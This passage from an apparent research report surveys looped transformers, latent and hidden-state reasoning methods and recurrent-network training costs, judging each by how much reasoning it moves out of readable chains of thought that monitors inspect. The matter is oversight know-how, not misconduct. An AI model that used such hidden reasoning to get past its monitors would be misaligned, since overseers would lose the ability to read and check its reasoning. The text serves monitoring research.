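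Loopie is the strongest evidence that loops help at equal compute, and it uses very few of them. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 20 billion weights, about 2 billion of which are active for each token. It runs layer 1 twice, then layer 2 twice, and so on, whereas Ouro and Huginn run a whole stack of layers before repeating it. In tests on a smaller version, Loopie's order performed slightly worse than the usual one at first but overtook it after about 1.2 trillion tokens.

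Gao and colleagues designed Loopie by starting from an ordinary model with 30 billion weights and 48 layers:

1. They halved the number of layers to 24 and ran each one twice, which left the computation unchanged.
2. Training software has to keep intermediate results from each stored layer. With half the layers, these took up half the memory, so each chip could process twice as much text at a time and worked more efficiently.
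3. They used the time this saved to enlarge the model to 27 wider layers, until a training step took as long as it did for the original.

They then trained both models on 800 billion tokens. Loopie started behind, overtook the ordinary model after about 600 billion tokens and stayed ahead. Four smaller pairs, with ordinary models of 150 million to 1 billion weights, gave the same result.

The two models took equal time, but Loopie's layers do about 1.42 times as much arithmetic per token. Loopie kept up only because the chips ran it more efficiently. A developer whose chips or software already run an ordinary model efficiently might gain less. A comparison with the 24-layer version from the first step would have helped, because that version matches the original in arithmetic as well.

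Gao and colleagues also compared extra loops with the same number of extra layers. The second loop compared most favorably with added layers, and the benefit of later loops fell quickly. Two loops is therefore the best-supported number at present for a developer training a large model on a fixed budget. Gao and colleagues say more could be worthwhile where the model is cheap to run, or where the software can adjust the number of loops to what each token needs.

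The amount of computation per loop isn't fixed either. In a mixture-of-experts model, a developer can offset the computation added by extra loops by sending each token through fewer experts on each pass. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) uses this method in a test design that raises layer passes from 10 to 60 with almost no change in total computation. A limited compute budget would then restrict the computation in each pass rather than the number of passes.

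### Turning up the loops after training

The number of loops is a software setting, so anyone who runs a looped model can change it quickly. Safety researchers worry that a developer could release a model with a few loops and later raise the number under pressure from competitors. How much the extra loops would help depends on how the developer trained the model.

Simply repeating layers clearly fails with ordinary models, whose layers have never had to process their own output. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (2026) ran four middle layers of a small Qwen3 model four times, without damping the changes. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely candidates for the next word, rose from about 13 to 1,054.

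Huginn averaged 32 loops in training and still works at 64. Its training counts varied widely, though, and by the published formula about one training batch in twenty should have used more than 64 loops. Its results at 64 therefore don't show that a looped model can run more loops than it trained with, although Huginn is the usual evidence for that claim.

When Prairie and colleagues ran their models with up to twice the average number of training loops, the gains levelled off near that average. They describe the loss after T loops as

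L(T) = L∞ + Ze^(−zT),

where L∞ is a floor that depends on how the model was trained, and Z and z describe how quickly the loss falls towards it. More loops bring the model closer to its floor but can't lower it. In one of their small models, trained with an average of eight loops, the loss was 3.28 with one loop, 2.97 with four and 2.95 with eight. Someone who raised that model from four loops to eight would gain hardly anything on ordinary text, although hard problems might benefit more.

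Simple tasks sometimes give more encouraging results. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), some looped models learned to add binary numbers much longer than any they had trained on, while others trained in the same way failed on numbers only slightly longer. The looped models' accuracy on the longer sums varied roughly ten times as much between training runs as that of ordinary transformers.

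Developers can therefore add loops later with little extra work only if they have already trained the model for the higher count. Otherwise, the model would need further training, and nobody has shown how much a large model would need. More loops also take more compute every time the model runs, so going from two loops of the whole stack to eight would take about four times as much compute per token. To judge how many loops a model such as Astra could usefully run, outsiders need to know the range of loop counts used in its training as well as the number it runs now.

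### The equal-depth argument

Defenders of looping often argue that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than an ordinary 64-layer model. The two models have the same opaque depth, which supports this argument.

Stacking a second copy of the looped model's 32 layers on top of the first would make a 64-layer model with exactly the same outputs, as long as each loop keeps its own keys and values. So some 64-layer model can compute anything the looped model can between two tokens. The reverse isn't true, because most 64-layer models have no repeated layers.

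This settles what the two designs can do, but not what they will learn in training. Repeated layers push a model towards step-by-step methods, and Huginn's developers hoped that having few weights would make it learn such methods instead of memorising answers. A looped model might then do more of its reasoning in hidden states than a 64-layer model does. The results in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* suggest that the difference is small at equal depth. But those tests, like the others described here, measured accuracy, and none had a monitor read the models' chains of thought.

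Huginn also shows that depth alone is a poor measure of what a model can do. At 32 loops it is about twice as deep as the 60-layer example, yet it gets more than half of a set of school maths problems wrong even when it writes out its working. A better comparison would measure the no-CoT time horizons of a looped and an ordinary model of equal depth and similar ability.

The argument also assumes that a developer is choosing between two models of the same depth. Loopie nearly fits this assumption, since its tokens pass through 54 layers, compared with 48 in the model it replaced. But a developer may instead run a 64-layer model through two loops, for 128 layer passes. Ordinary models have deepened slowly, partly because each new layer adds weights that the developer has to train and store, while a second loop adds no weights.

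## What happens when a model feeds back its hidden state instead of a word?

A looped transformer takes extra steps before it outputs a token, but what it computes near the top of the stack normally still reaches the first layer only through that token. Some designs feed the hidden state into the next pass, in place of a token or along with one.

### What a sampled token leaves out

A model working on a proof might give the next word a 40 per cent chance of being "suppose" and a 35 per cent chance of being "since". If the sampling routine picks "since", the next pass receives the embedding of "since", which would be the same if the model had been 99 per cent sure of it. That embedding doesn't include the odds for either word or anything the last layer had computed about later steps.

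The stored keys and values keep some of the information in a hidden state, but only layers above the one that produced it can use it. The last layer has no layers above it, so the software doesn't store its output.

Wang and colleagues measured what information the first layer lacks as a result. They gave their model short texts that stated a required count and a completed count, followed by irrelevant lines and a colon. They trained a simple classifier to tell from the hidden state at the colon whether the two counts matched. An ordinary colon has the same embedding in every text, so at the input to the first layer the classifier did no better than chance. When they mixed the last layer's hidden state from the previous position into that input, the classifier was right 99.6 per cent of the time. They caution that this shows the information is available, but not that the model uses it.

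The hidden state can hold thousands of times as many bits as a token, but a model that passes on only the token loses less than this suggests. Training shapes the last layer's output to predict the next token, which the next pass receives anyway. In *Attention Latent Feedback*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) fed back the output of different layers in two small models. In both, a layer slightly below the last worked best, though the improvement over the last layer was tiny.

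### Coconut, the 2024 starting point

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, December 2024) describes Coconut, a method that gives a language model two modes. A marker after the question switches the model to latent mode, in which the last hidden state of each pass becomes the next input embedding. After a fixed number of passes, a second marker switches the model back to ordinary text, and it writes the answer.

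An ordinary model has never received its own hidden states as input, so it has to learn to use them. Hao and colleagues adapted the method of Deng and colleagues, who had deleted written steps a little at a time:

1. They trained the model on complete written solutions.
2. They replaced the first written step with one or two latent passes and trained the model to produce the rest.
3. They replaced the first two steps, then the first three, until no written steps remained.

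The training score counted only the text after the latent passes. Training therefore rewarded hidden states that made the later text easier to predict, whether or not they encoded the sentences they had replaced.

The main experiments used GPT-2 on school maths problems (GSM8K) and two sets of logic puzzles with invented words. A typical puzzle lists statements such as "Every terpus is a brimpus" and asks whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. ProsQA, the harder set, has more dead ends. These are the percentages of correct answers:

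| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Same stages, meaningless pause tokens instead of hidden states | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Same stages, nothing in place of the steps | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Trained on answers only | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |

Counting each latent pass as a token, Coconut averaged 8 tokens on GSM8K and 14 on ProsQA, compared with 25 and 49 for the written chain of thought. On GSM8K, Coconut took about a third of the time, but its accuracy was nearly 9 percentage points lower.

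Coconut beat written reasoning on ProsQA, but a model that used pause tokens, which carry no result from one pass to the next, came within half a point of Coconut's score. Nearly all of the gain over written reasoning must therefore have come from the staged training. Hao and colleagues suggest that a lack of computation may not have been what limited models on these puzzles. GSM8K gives better evidence for feedback, because Coconut beat the pause tokens by 10 points there.

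The model also needed to train on written reasoning before it could learn latent reasoning. When Hao and colleagues skipped the stages and trained it on latent passes from the start, it scored 14.4 per cent on GSM8K, below the model trained only on answers.

Coconut helped larger models less. Compared with training on answers only, it raised accuracy on GSM8K from 26.0 to 31.7 per cent for Llama 3.2-3B and from 42.2 to 43.6 per cent for Llama 3-8B, while GPT-2 gained almost 18 points. The settings differed: the Llama models had less training and one latent pass per step instead of two. Hao and colleagues also suspect that long pretraining on language makes it harder to switch to reasoning in hidden states.

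CODI, a successor, trains a student model to match, at certain points, the hidden states of a teacher model that reasons in writing. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) still studied both methods on models of 4 billion weights or fewer. Other researchers have since tried feeding back blends of tokens, inventing new symbols, or keeping the text and adding the hidden state to it.

### Can one state hold several lines of thought?

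Hao and colleagues offered a more ambitious explanation for the ProsQA result, arguing that a hidden state can represent several possible next steps at once, so the model doesn't have to choose one as it would in a written chain.

This is mathematically possible. A network can represent each idea as a direction in the space of its hidden states, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, a great many directions are almost at right angles to one another. Suppose that

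h = 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.2c,

where a, b and c are directions of length 1 that stand for three candidate steps. A later layer can check for b by computing h·b, which comes to about 0.3 because a·b and c·b are close to zero. The network could then look up what follows from all three candidates at once. Repeating this would amount to a breadth-first search, which covers everything one step away, then everything two steps away, and so on.

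The researchers looked for such a search by interrupting Coconut after a few latent passes and making it continue in words. In one puzzle with four possible first steps, "lempus" had the highest probability after the first pass, at 0.33. After the second pass, the model gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which follows from "grimpus" and not from "lempus", so the first pass hadn't fixed the choice. But any language model spreads its probability over several words when the next word is uncertain. And since the pause-token model solved about as many of these puzzles, a search could have taken place within the layers without any hidden state passing the candidates from one step to the next.

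Soft thinking applies the same idea to existing models. Instead of picking a token, the software feeds back the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities:

input = Σ pᵢeᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of token i and eᵢ its embedding. The result lies between embeddings the model already knows, so it can make some sense of the input without further training. *Soft Thinking* (2025) reported higher accuracy and shorter outputs in mathematics and coding, and attributed them to the parallel exploration of several paths.

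In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found little sign of this. The three reasoning models they tested, each with 32 billion weights, averaged 72.1, 80.1 and 79.2 per cent across eight tests with blends, compared with 78.5, 82.4 and 83.0 per cent with ordinary sampled text.

They then examined nearly a million reasoning steps from one of the models. At each step, they compared its prediction after the blend with its predictions after only the most likely token and only the second most likely token. The prediction after the blend was usually nearly the same as the one after the top token, and often had almost nothing in common with the one after the second.

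In a further test, the researchers chose points where the two leading tokens led to different continuations, blended them 60 to 40, and translated the hidden state at each layer into its nearest words. Traces of both continuations grew over the first two or three layers, then the first came to dominate and the second faded. If this happens at every step, the model follows roughly the same path as if it had always chosen the most probable word, which tends to produce generic and repetitive reasoning.

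Adding random noise to the probabilities before blending them raised the averages to 79.6, 83.0 and 83.4 per cent, between 0.4 and 1.1 points above ordinary sampling. The gains are small, and Wu and colleagues tried seven noise settings before choosing one.

Their experiments are strong evidence against parallel search in models trained only on text. They don't rule it out in a model trained from early on to use hidden states, although Wu and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning or reinforcement learning alone would produce it. For now, someone monitoring a soft-thinking model could follow most of its reasoning by reading the top token of each blend. This supports Brown-Cohen and colleagues' decision to count blends as readable, at least until a developer trains a model to use the rest of the blend.

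Reinforcement learning also depends on randomness, because it compares several attempts at the same problem. Coconut's latent passes are the same every time, so the attempts don't differ until the model starts to write. Noisy blends differ between attempts, and the training algorithm can calculate their probability. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to them, but reports that a model's reasoning can degrade or repeat itself when the blends are unfamiliar.

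### Symbols with no human meaning

Another way around this problem is to keep sampling tokens but stop using words. *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) adds new symbols to a model's vocabulary, with labels such as A, F and BB, that initially have no meaning. Where a reasoning model would write eight steps of algebra about a car journey, this model prints about a dozen of these symbols and then the answer.

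The difficulty is getting the symbols to do anything useful. The training at IBM went as follows:

1. The researchers took problems with written solutions and put a string of random symbols between each solution and its answer. They set the attention so that the symbols' positions could draw on the written solution, while the answer could draw only on the question and the symbols. Anything useful in the solution had to pass through the symbols' positions.
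2. They removed the written solutions, had the model produce symbols from the question alone, and trained it to answer correctly after them.
3. They repeated both steps, using the model's own symbols instead of random ones.
4. They applied reinforcement learning, with another model grading the answers that followed each string.

Ramji and colleagues report using up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens than with a written chain of thought, with comparable performance on competition mathematics, questions that require combining several facts, and general instructions. That is better than Coconut's result on GSM8K, but 11.6 times is the largest saving they found, and the saving will be smaller on other tasks.

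Some symbols became common and most stayed rare, much like words in a language. Ramji and colleagues take this as a sign that the model reuses meaningful patterns. A safety team that compiled a dictionary of the symbols would probably still miss much of what the model computes. During the first training step, information from the written solution passes through both the choice of symbol and the hidden states at the symbols' positions, which later layers can read directly. Two identical strings of symbols could therefore accompany quite different computations. The positions may also help the model by giving it more room to work in parallel, as filler does.

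An earlier method would give a translator more evidence of what each code means. *Token Assorted* (2025) replaces the opening of a written chain of thought with codes, for example one for every 16 tokens of text, and leaves the rest in words. Each code stands for a particular passage, at least at first. Ramji and colleagues deliberately avoided this link so that their model could find ways of reasoning that nobody had written down.

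### Keeping the words and adding the state

Wang and colleagues' full-bandwidth transformer, published in August 2026, still samples and prints every token. The token's embedding then filters the hidden state that goes into the next pass. The researchers chose filtering because they feared that if the two were simply added, the model would learn to ignore the hidden state, which was the unfamiliar input. They saw no sign of that in a smaller trial, and addition may work just as well.

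Training is harder than running the model. Each position needs the finished hidden state of the one before, so an exact method would have to go through the text one token at a time, which is slow on modern chips. Wang and colleagues approximate it with several passes over the whole text. For "The cat sat on the mat":

- The first pass is ordinary. It produces a last-layer state for every word.
- The second pass shifts those states one place to the right. The state from "The" goes into the input for "cat", the state from "cat" into the input for "sat", and so on, all in parallel.
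- A third pass does the same with the states from the second.

The training algorithm scores the next-word predictions from every pass and sends corrections back through all the passes. With three passes, it can adjust a hidden state based on how that state affects predictions two feedback steps later.

Extra passes take time, so the researchers used single passes for the first 75 per cent of training. They worried that a model trained on only two or three passes would become unstable when it generated hundreds of tokens, each fed by the last. A model trained on at most two passes did become unstable when tested with more. In a run of 200 billion tokens, giving 3 per cent of the training batches a third pass fixed this, and the model stayed stable through 1,000 passes. The same method failed in a run of 400 billion tokens, but using three passes throughout the last quarter of training solved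 the problem. This raised the computation needed for pretraining to about 1.5 times that of an ordinary run.

The models each have about a billion weights. The table gives percentage scores for the model trained on 400 billion tokens with the recipe that uses more compute, after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. On the coding tests (HumanEval and MBPP), the model gets three attempts at each problem.

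| Test | Ordinary model, 400 billion tokens | Feedback model, feedback off | Feedback on | Feedback on, second pass over the prompt | Ordinary model, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4 | 68.1 | 70.7 | 73.1 | 70.1 |
| MATH-500 | 46.4 | 45.4 | 49.0 | 48.8 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval | 44.9 | 45.7 | 46.4 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| MBPP | 40.3 | 40.2 | 41.4 | 42.3 | 41.9 |

The cleanest comparison is between feedback off and feedback on, because the weights are the same. Feedback added between 0.7 and 3.6 points. With a second pass over the prompt, the model beat the ordinary trillion-token model on three of the four tests, although its pretraining had used only about 60 per cent as much computation. The margins are modest, and chance can easily move a score by two points on a test of 500 problems. Before instruction tuning, feedback didn't reliably help on MATH-500. It made little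 difference on tests of writing and instruction following, which the researchers ran only after that tuning.

Once trained, the model is cheap to run. In a speed test, feedback slowed it by 2.3 per cent.

Xiong and colleagues tested the design independently and found a smaller benefit. They trained mixture-of-experts models with 1.6 to 4 billion weights, of which at most 162 million are active for each token. For the smallest model, full-bandwidth feedback helped as much as training on 1.18 times as much text, compared with the roughly 1.5 times that Wang and colleagues had reported. But two passes over the last quarter of training take about 1.25 times as much computation, so on this evidence a developer with plenty of text would do better to train an ordinary model for longer. The trial was less demanding than the original in one respect, because it scored the models only on given text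 and didn't test them on writing out solutions, where Wang and colleagues had seen gains.

Xiong and colleagues' own design lets every part of the network read the deeper layers' output from the previous token. This helped as much as training on 1.38 times as much text. It raised average accuracy on 17 tests from 45.1 to 47.0 per cent, while the full-bandwidth design reached 46.3. But they conclude that a developer who can freely enlarge both the model and its training text would gain about as much by using the extra computation to do so. Feedback makes more sense when good text is scarce or the model has to stay small.

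They also list nine earlier designs that pass hidden states from one token to the next, seven of them from 2026. One, Recycler, comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Industrial laboratories are interested, though the list doesn't show that anyone has used such a design in a leading model.

### Does the written reasoning go away?

Coconut, soft thinking and Ramji and colleagues' symbols all replace written reasoning, and their main attraction is that they save tokens. Full-bandwidth feedback keeps the written reasoning. If the model did much of its reasoning in the hidden state, though, the text should still get shorter, because the model would have less to write down.

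So far, feedback has barely shortened the written reasoning. On the tests in the table, before instruction tuning, it cut the median solution from 486 tokens to 467 on MATH-500 and from 231 to 224 on GSM8K, but lengthened it from 96 to 108 on HumanEval. The text often got shorter when the model worked without sample solutions, but instruction tuning weakened this effect. Wang and colleagues suspect that their model learned to spell everything out again from the training examples, which came from models without feedback. If they are right, training the model on its own attempts would remove one of the things that keep its reasoning in the text, especially if the reward also favoured short answers.

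When Coconut skips written steps, a reader can see that they are missing, but a full-bandwidth model writes a chain of thought that looks complete, and the reader can't tell how much of the work happened outside the text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their design makes monitoring harder, but neither they nor Xiong and colleagues had a monitor read the models' reasoning.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that the model makes little use of the extra depth that feedback allows. When a service resumes an old conversation, it has to rebuild the stored keys and values, which with feedback would normally mean replaying every token in order. Wang and colleagues instead rebuilt them with a few parallel passes. After three passes, the model's top choice for the next token matched the original run at 99.88 per cent of positions. Three passes can carry a hidden result through only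 two feedback steps, so the hidden state at the four-hundredth token can't have depended much on a longer chain of unwritten steps. If the 60-layer example model behaved the same way, it would really use a depth of about 15,500 steps, while the design allows 5.16 million after 1,000 tokens.

This result comes from only four solutions, averaging 420 tokens, and it reflects the model's training as much as its design. Corrections never reached back more than two feedback steps, so training didn't reward the model for making a longer hidden plan. Reinforcement learning over long tasks might reward one. Wang and colleagues outline how to do this kind of training but haven't tried it.

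It is also unclear how the benefit changes with model size. Wang and colleagues expect larger models to benefit more, because a deeper stack has more to feed back, but Coconut's gains shrank as the models grew. School maths problems can't be used to find out, because the strongest models already solve most of them without writing any steps. Testers could, however, check directly how much a large full-bandwidth model relies on the feedback, by turning it off without changing the weights. Doing this to the billion-weight model lowered its scores by less than 4 points on every test, so it could do nearly all of its work with the text alone. A much bigger drop on long, hard tasks would show that a model had come to rely on reasoning that isn't in its text.

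## Why has computing cost favoured transformers, and is that changing?

Transformers displaced recurrent networks, which are decades older, largely because transformers train much faster on the same chips. A developer who wanted a model to carry its reasoning from token to token in hidden states has therefore had to accept far slower training. That disadvantage may be shrinking, because researchers have found ways to train recurrent networks with less computation and because developers now use more of their computation for reinforcement learning, where transformers have less of an advantage.

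### The cost of waiting

A transformer generating text has to finish each token before it can start the next. In pretraining, the text already exists, so the model can process a whole passage at once. With a passage of 4,096 tokens, for example, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, and a single pass produces 4,096 next-token predictions to score. Each layer processes every position before the next layer starts. A 60-layer model therefore needs 60 layer steps, one after another, to make its predictions and about 60 more to work out how to change its weights.

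Now suppose that the last layer's hidden state at each position feeds into the first layer at the next position. Knowing the text no longer helps much, because part of the second token's input doesn't exist until the first token has passed through all 60 layers. The amount of arithmetic hardly changes, but the forward run now takes 60 × 4,096 = 245,760 steps that each depend on the one before, and so does the backward run.

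Older recurrent networks pass their state from one token to the next within each layer, so they need fewer sequential steps. Layer 2 can process the first token while layer 1 processes the second. With 60 layers, processing 4,096 tokens takes 4,096 + 59 = 4,155 steps.

Waiting is inefficient because AI chips are built to do thousands of multiplications at once. A chip that processes one token at a time has to fetch the weights from memory for each token, but if it processes thousands of tokens together, it can fetch the weights once and use them for every token.

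A developer can keep the chips busier by running many texts in parallel, but only up to a point. In a training step that covers 4,096 texts of 4,096 tokens each (16.8 million tokens) on 10,000 chips, a transformer can process about 1,700 tokens per chip at once. The model with feedback can process only one token from each text at a time, which is less than one per chip. Adding more texts to each step would help, but eventually the extra texts add little to what the model learns from that step.

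### Backpropagation through time

Training software runs a network forwards, measures the error, and works back through the same steps to find how much each weight contributed to it. In a recurrent network, those steps run through the text as well as the layers, so engineers call the method backpropagation through time.

The backward run needs the intermediate results of the forward run. In the 60-layer example, storing one hidden state of 8,192 16-bit numbers for each layer and token takes about 4 gigabytes for a 4,096-token text. A transformer needs this memory too, but it can use its chips efficiently while processing one text at a time. A sequential model has to process many texts at once to use its chips efficiently, and storing the results for all of them until the backward run takes about a terabyte for 256 texts.

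The software can instead discard most intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (Keiblinger, 2025) used this method to keep memory roughly constant as sequences got longer, though training time still grew in proportion to their length. Its model predicts a programmer's next keystrokes from a series of terminal screens. A transformer processes each screen in parallel, and a recurrent network carries information from one screen to the next. Runs on longer series were slower at first but eventually reached a lower loss than runs on shorter series in the same total time. So sequential training can be worth the extra time, at least when each sequential step covers a whole screen instead of one token.

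Training also requires the error signal to pass back through every step without growing or shrinking too much. If each step multiplies the signal by 1.01, it grows by a factor of 5 × 10¹⁷ over 4,096 steps, and if each step multiplies it by 0.99, it shrinks to almost nothing. Two classic designs, the LSTM and the GRU, reduce this problem with gates, which are learned controls that let a network keep part of its state nearly unchanged. Developers can also stop the backward pass early, as Huginn's did for its loops, but training then rewards only short-range use of the state.

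### Parallel scans

Mamba and DeltaNet avoid most of the waiting because software can merge neighbouring updates before it knows the state they will act on. A parallel scan uses this to find the state at every position:

1. Each position merges its update with the one immediately to its left, so that it covers two tokens.
2. Each position merges the result with the one two places to its left, so that it covers four.
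3. The distance doubles every round. After 12 rounds, every position covers all the text before it, because 2¹² is 4,096.

A model with sixty layers needs 720 such rounds. The simplest form of the scan does more total work than processing the text in order, so many models use a compromise. *ParaTTT* (Loo, Tumma and colleagues, 2026) explains that the software splits the text into chunks, processes the tokens within each chunk by large matrix multiplications, and passes only the state from one chunk to the next. With chunks of 64 tokens, a 4,096-token text needs 64 chunk steps per layer. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) describes an algorithm that let researchers train DeltaNet in parallel and use it in language models of moderate size. Developers have since used similar designs in much larger models.

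### The parallelism trade-off

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, suggested that the parallelism behind this speed also causes the TC⁰ limit on what a transformer can do in one pass. They proposed that any design that parallelises as well as a transformer will have similar limits. They called this idea speculative and said the limits might help a model learn by leaving it fewer kinds of solution to search through.

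Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, put the trade-off more precisely. They compared how deep a circuit has to be to reproduce each design on a text of n tokens:

- A transformer needs a depth proportional to log n. For texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, log n is 16 to 20.
- A linear recurrence needs at most about three times as much.
- A nonlinear recurrence probably needs a depth proportional to (log n)², or 256 to 400 for the same texts, if the precision of its numbers grows only with log n. With much higher precision, it probably can't be parallelised to anything like this degree.

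The limits for nonlinear networks rest on unproved conjectures. In theory, they also allow a nonlinear recurrence to train with 16 to 20 times the sequential delay of a transformer, given enough processors, rather than the thousands of times that the example with 245,760 steps might suggest.

The extra power showed up in small experiments. One task resembled the locker puzzle, except that the list was in order, so a network could follow the chain in one left-to-right reading. The researchers trained several designs on cases with up to 100 locations and tested them on up to 300. All of them did well at the trained sizes, but only the nonlinear recurrent network stayed almost perfect on the longer lists. In a second task, multiplying long series of small matrices, DeltaNet also did well, while the transformer and Mamba did poorly. A linear recurrence can therefore gain some serial ability over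 a transformer with little loss of speed, as the theory predicts.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that many tasks are inherently serial, including mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and some kinds of decision-making. If so, developers have a reason to pay for serial computation somewhere in their systems.

The trade-off has happened to help monitoring. A design that software can run exactly in a few parallel rounds can't have a very high opaque serial depth. So as long as developers chose designs that were cheap to pretrain, they also got models that had to write out long reasoning.

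### Solving for every state at once

Nonlinear updates don't merge neatly, so an ordinary scan fails. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, get round this with Newton's method, a standard way to solve equations by improving a guess. If the network's rule is hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where h is the state and x the input, a text of 4,096 tokens gives 4,096 equations. The software then works as follows:

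1. It guesses all 4,096 states.
2. It applies f to every guess in parallel and compares the results with the guesses for the next positions. The mismatch at position t is rₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ) − hₜ.
3. It replaces f near each guess with a linear approximation, whose slopes form a matrix Jₜ. The correction δₜ to each guess then follows δₜ = Jₜδₜ₋₁ + rₜ, which is a linear recurrence, so a parallel scan can solve it.
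4. It corrects the guesses and repeats the process until the mismatches are negligible.

In the worst case this takes as many repetitions as there are tokens, which would be slower than running the network in order. Three repetitions were always enough for the networks in the study. On 4,096 tokens, that means about 36 scan rounds per layer instead of 4,096 updates.

The slopes are a bigger obstacle. With 8,192 numbers in the state, each J has 67 million entries. Storing one J per token at 16 bits per entry would take about 550 gigabytes for a single layer on a 4,096-token text. Danieli and colleagues at Apple therefore simplified the LSTM and the GRU so that the numbers in the state hardly interact during an update. Almost all the entries in J are then zero, and the layers in between have to mix the numbers instead.

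Their method ran up to 665 times as fast as a naive implementation that took one token at a time, but that figure isn't a comparison with a transformer. Mamba's software is a fairer baseline. On texts of 512 tokens, the method's fastest version ran the simplified GRU 2.6 times as fast as Mamba's software, and the simplified LSTM 1.5 times as fast. The researchers also trained language models with about 7 billion weights. Mamba-2 had the best (lowest) perplexity, at 8.62, followed by the LSTM at 9.16, the GRU at 9.19 and a transformer at 9.55. But all four scored between 23 and 27 per cent on a broad knowledge test where guessing gets 25, so these results are weak evidence about models strong enough to reason at length.

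Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, object that removing the interactions gives up much of what makes nonlinear networks powerful, and that nobody knows in advance how many repetitions a new design will need. Their own network processes the text in order. They limit the computing time by using few such layers and by making the state a matrix instead of a list. A matrix can hold more and suits the parts of a chip that multiply matrices. In a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion weights, a hybrid of their layers and attention had a perplexity 0.4 to 0.5 points lower than a similar hybrid with an improved DeltaNet. Replacing just one recurrent layer in an existing hybrid brought similar gains in accuracy and barely slowed training.

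That last result matters for monitoring because a single nonlinear layer extends the opaque path by at least one step per token. On a text of 131,072 tokens, it adds more than 131,000 steps to a model that might otherwise have about 5,000. The measured depth can therefore rise at least 25-fold for very little money, though the model can't use all of that depth for general reasoning because the path can't return to the lower layers.

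Loo and colleagues deal with a more elaborate kind of state, a small neural network whose weights change with every token. Earlier methods processed a block of tokens together using the weights from the start of the block, so they ignored changes to those weights within the block. ParaTTT estimates the weight corrections for all the tokens, works out the resulting weights, recalculates the corrections and repeats. At 4,096 tokens, ParaTTT with two rounds of refinement matched the accuracy of the older block method and calculated the weight updates 32 times as fast. A complete model with 340 million weights trained only 4.9 times as fast, because the rest of the network also takes time. Models with up to 1.3 billion weights, the largest tested, did about as well as transformers of the same size.

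These methods all speed up training less when a network relies heavily on hidden serial reasoning. If three linear scans reproduce a network's states to within the solver's tolerance, the network isn't relying on thousands of truly serial steps for that text. Newton's method should need more repetitions as a network learns to do longer chains of computation, so a developer could track the number of repetitions for an early sign of hidden reasoning. But a model trained this way runs its exact update when it writes, so later training could teach it to use serial depth that it didn't use in pretraining. An analyst also can't assume that three repetitions will be enough for every text.

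### How much does reinforcement learning change the sum?

In reinforcement learning, a model has to write an attempt before anything can score it. In a 60-layer model, writing 4,096 tokens takes 245,760 layer steps that must run one after another, with or without recurrent feedback. The more of its budget a developer spends this way, the less it benefits from the transformer's speed on known text.

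Developers rarely publish the split. By a common estimate, pretraining until recently took about a hundred times as much computation as all later training. When xAI announced Grok 4 in 2025, it seemed to imply that reinforcement learning had taken about as much as pretraining. One company's announcement is thin evidence for the whole industry, but a simple calculation shows how much the share matters. If reinforcement learning makes up a share r of a transformer's training cost, and recurrence makes only pretraining k times as expensive, the total cost rises by a factor of

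(1 − r)k + r.

| Pretraining penalty (k) | r = 1% | r = 50% | r = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| 5 times | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 100 times | 99 | 50.5 | 10.9 |

With a naive sequential training method, recurrence takes far too much compute even if reinforcement learning makes up a very large share of training. The full-bandwidth transformer's developers reported a compute penalty of 1.5 times for pretraining. At that penalty, an equal split between pretraining and reinforcement learning reduces the overall extra compute to a quarter. More efficient training methods therefore matter more than the shift towards reinforcement learning, although each increases the other's effect.

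The formula favours recurrent models because it assumes they face no penalty in reinforcement learning. Once an attempt is finished, its text is known, so a transformer can process it all in parallel to update its weights. A model with feedback has to work back through time. Danieli and colleagues point out that this backward pass is always linear once the states are known, so a single scan can handle it without Newton's method. In reinforcement learning, the model has already computed the states while writing, so the software could save them and avoid the repeated guesses that Newton's method needs to find them. For feedback through a whole stack of layers, however, the matrices of derivatives would still be too big to store.

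Reinforcement learning can't simply replace pretraining either. A pretraining text gives the model thousands of predictions to learn from, while an attempt at a problem may give it only one score. An untrained model would also almost never score well.

### Adding recurrence late

A developer could avoid most of the pretraining penalty by training an ordinary transformer first and making it recurrent afterwards. Mozer and colleagues suggest this, with shortened backward passes to limit computation in the later stage. They think transformers are well suited to this approach because each layer adds its output to a running total that all the layers share, so deep and shallow layers already represent information in similar ways.

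The evidence is strongest for loops. Mozer and colleagues cite several models that gained loops through fine-tuning alone, although loops usually add only modest depth.

The published results for hidden-state feedback are weaker. Coconut's gains shrank as its models grew, and the full-bandwidth transformer, which switched to feedback after three-quarters of its pretraining, had only about a billion weights. A large laboratory could test the method on a strong model for a small fraction of the cost of a new pretraining run, so we can't infer much about what laboratories have tried from a lack of public results at that scale.

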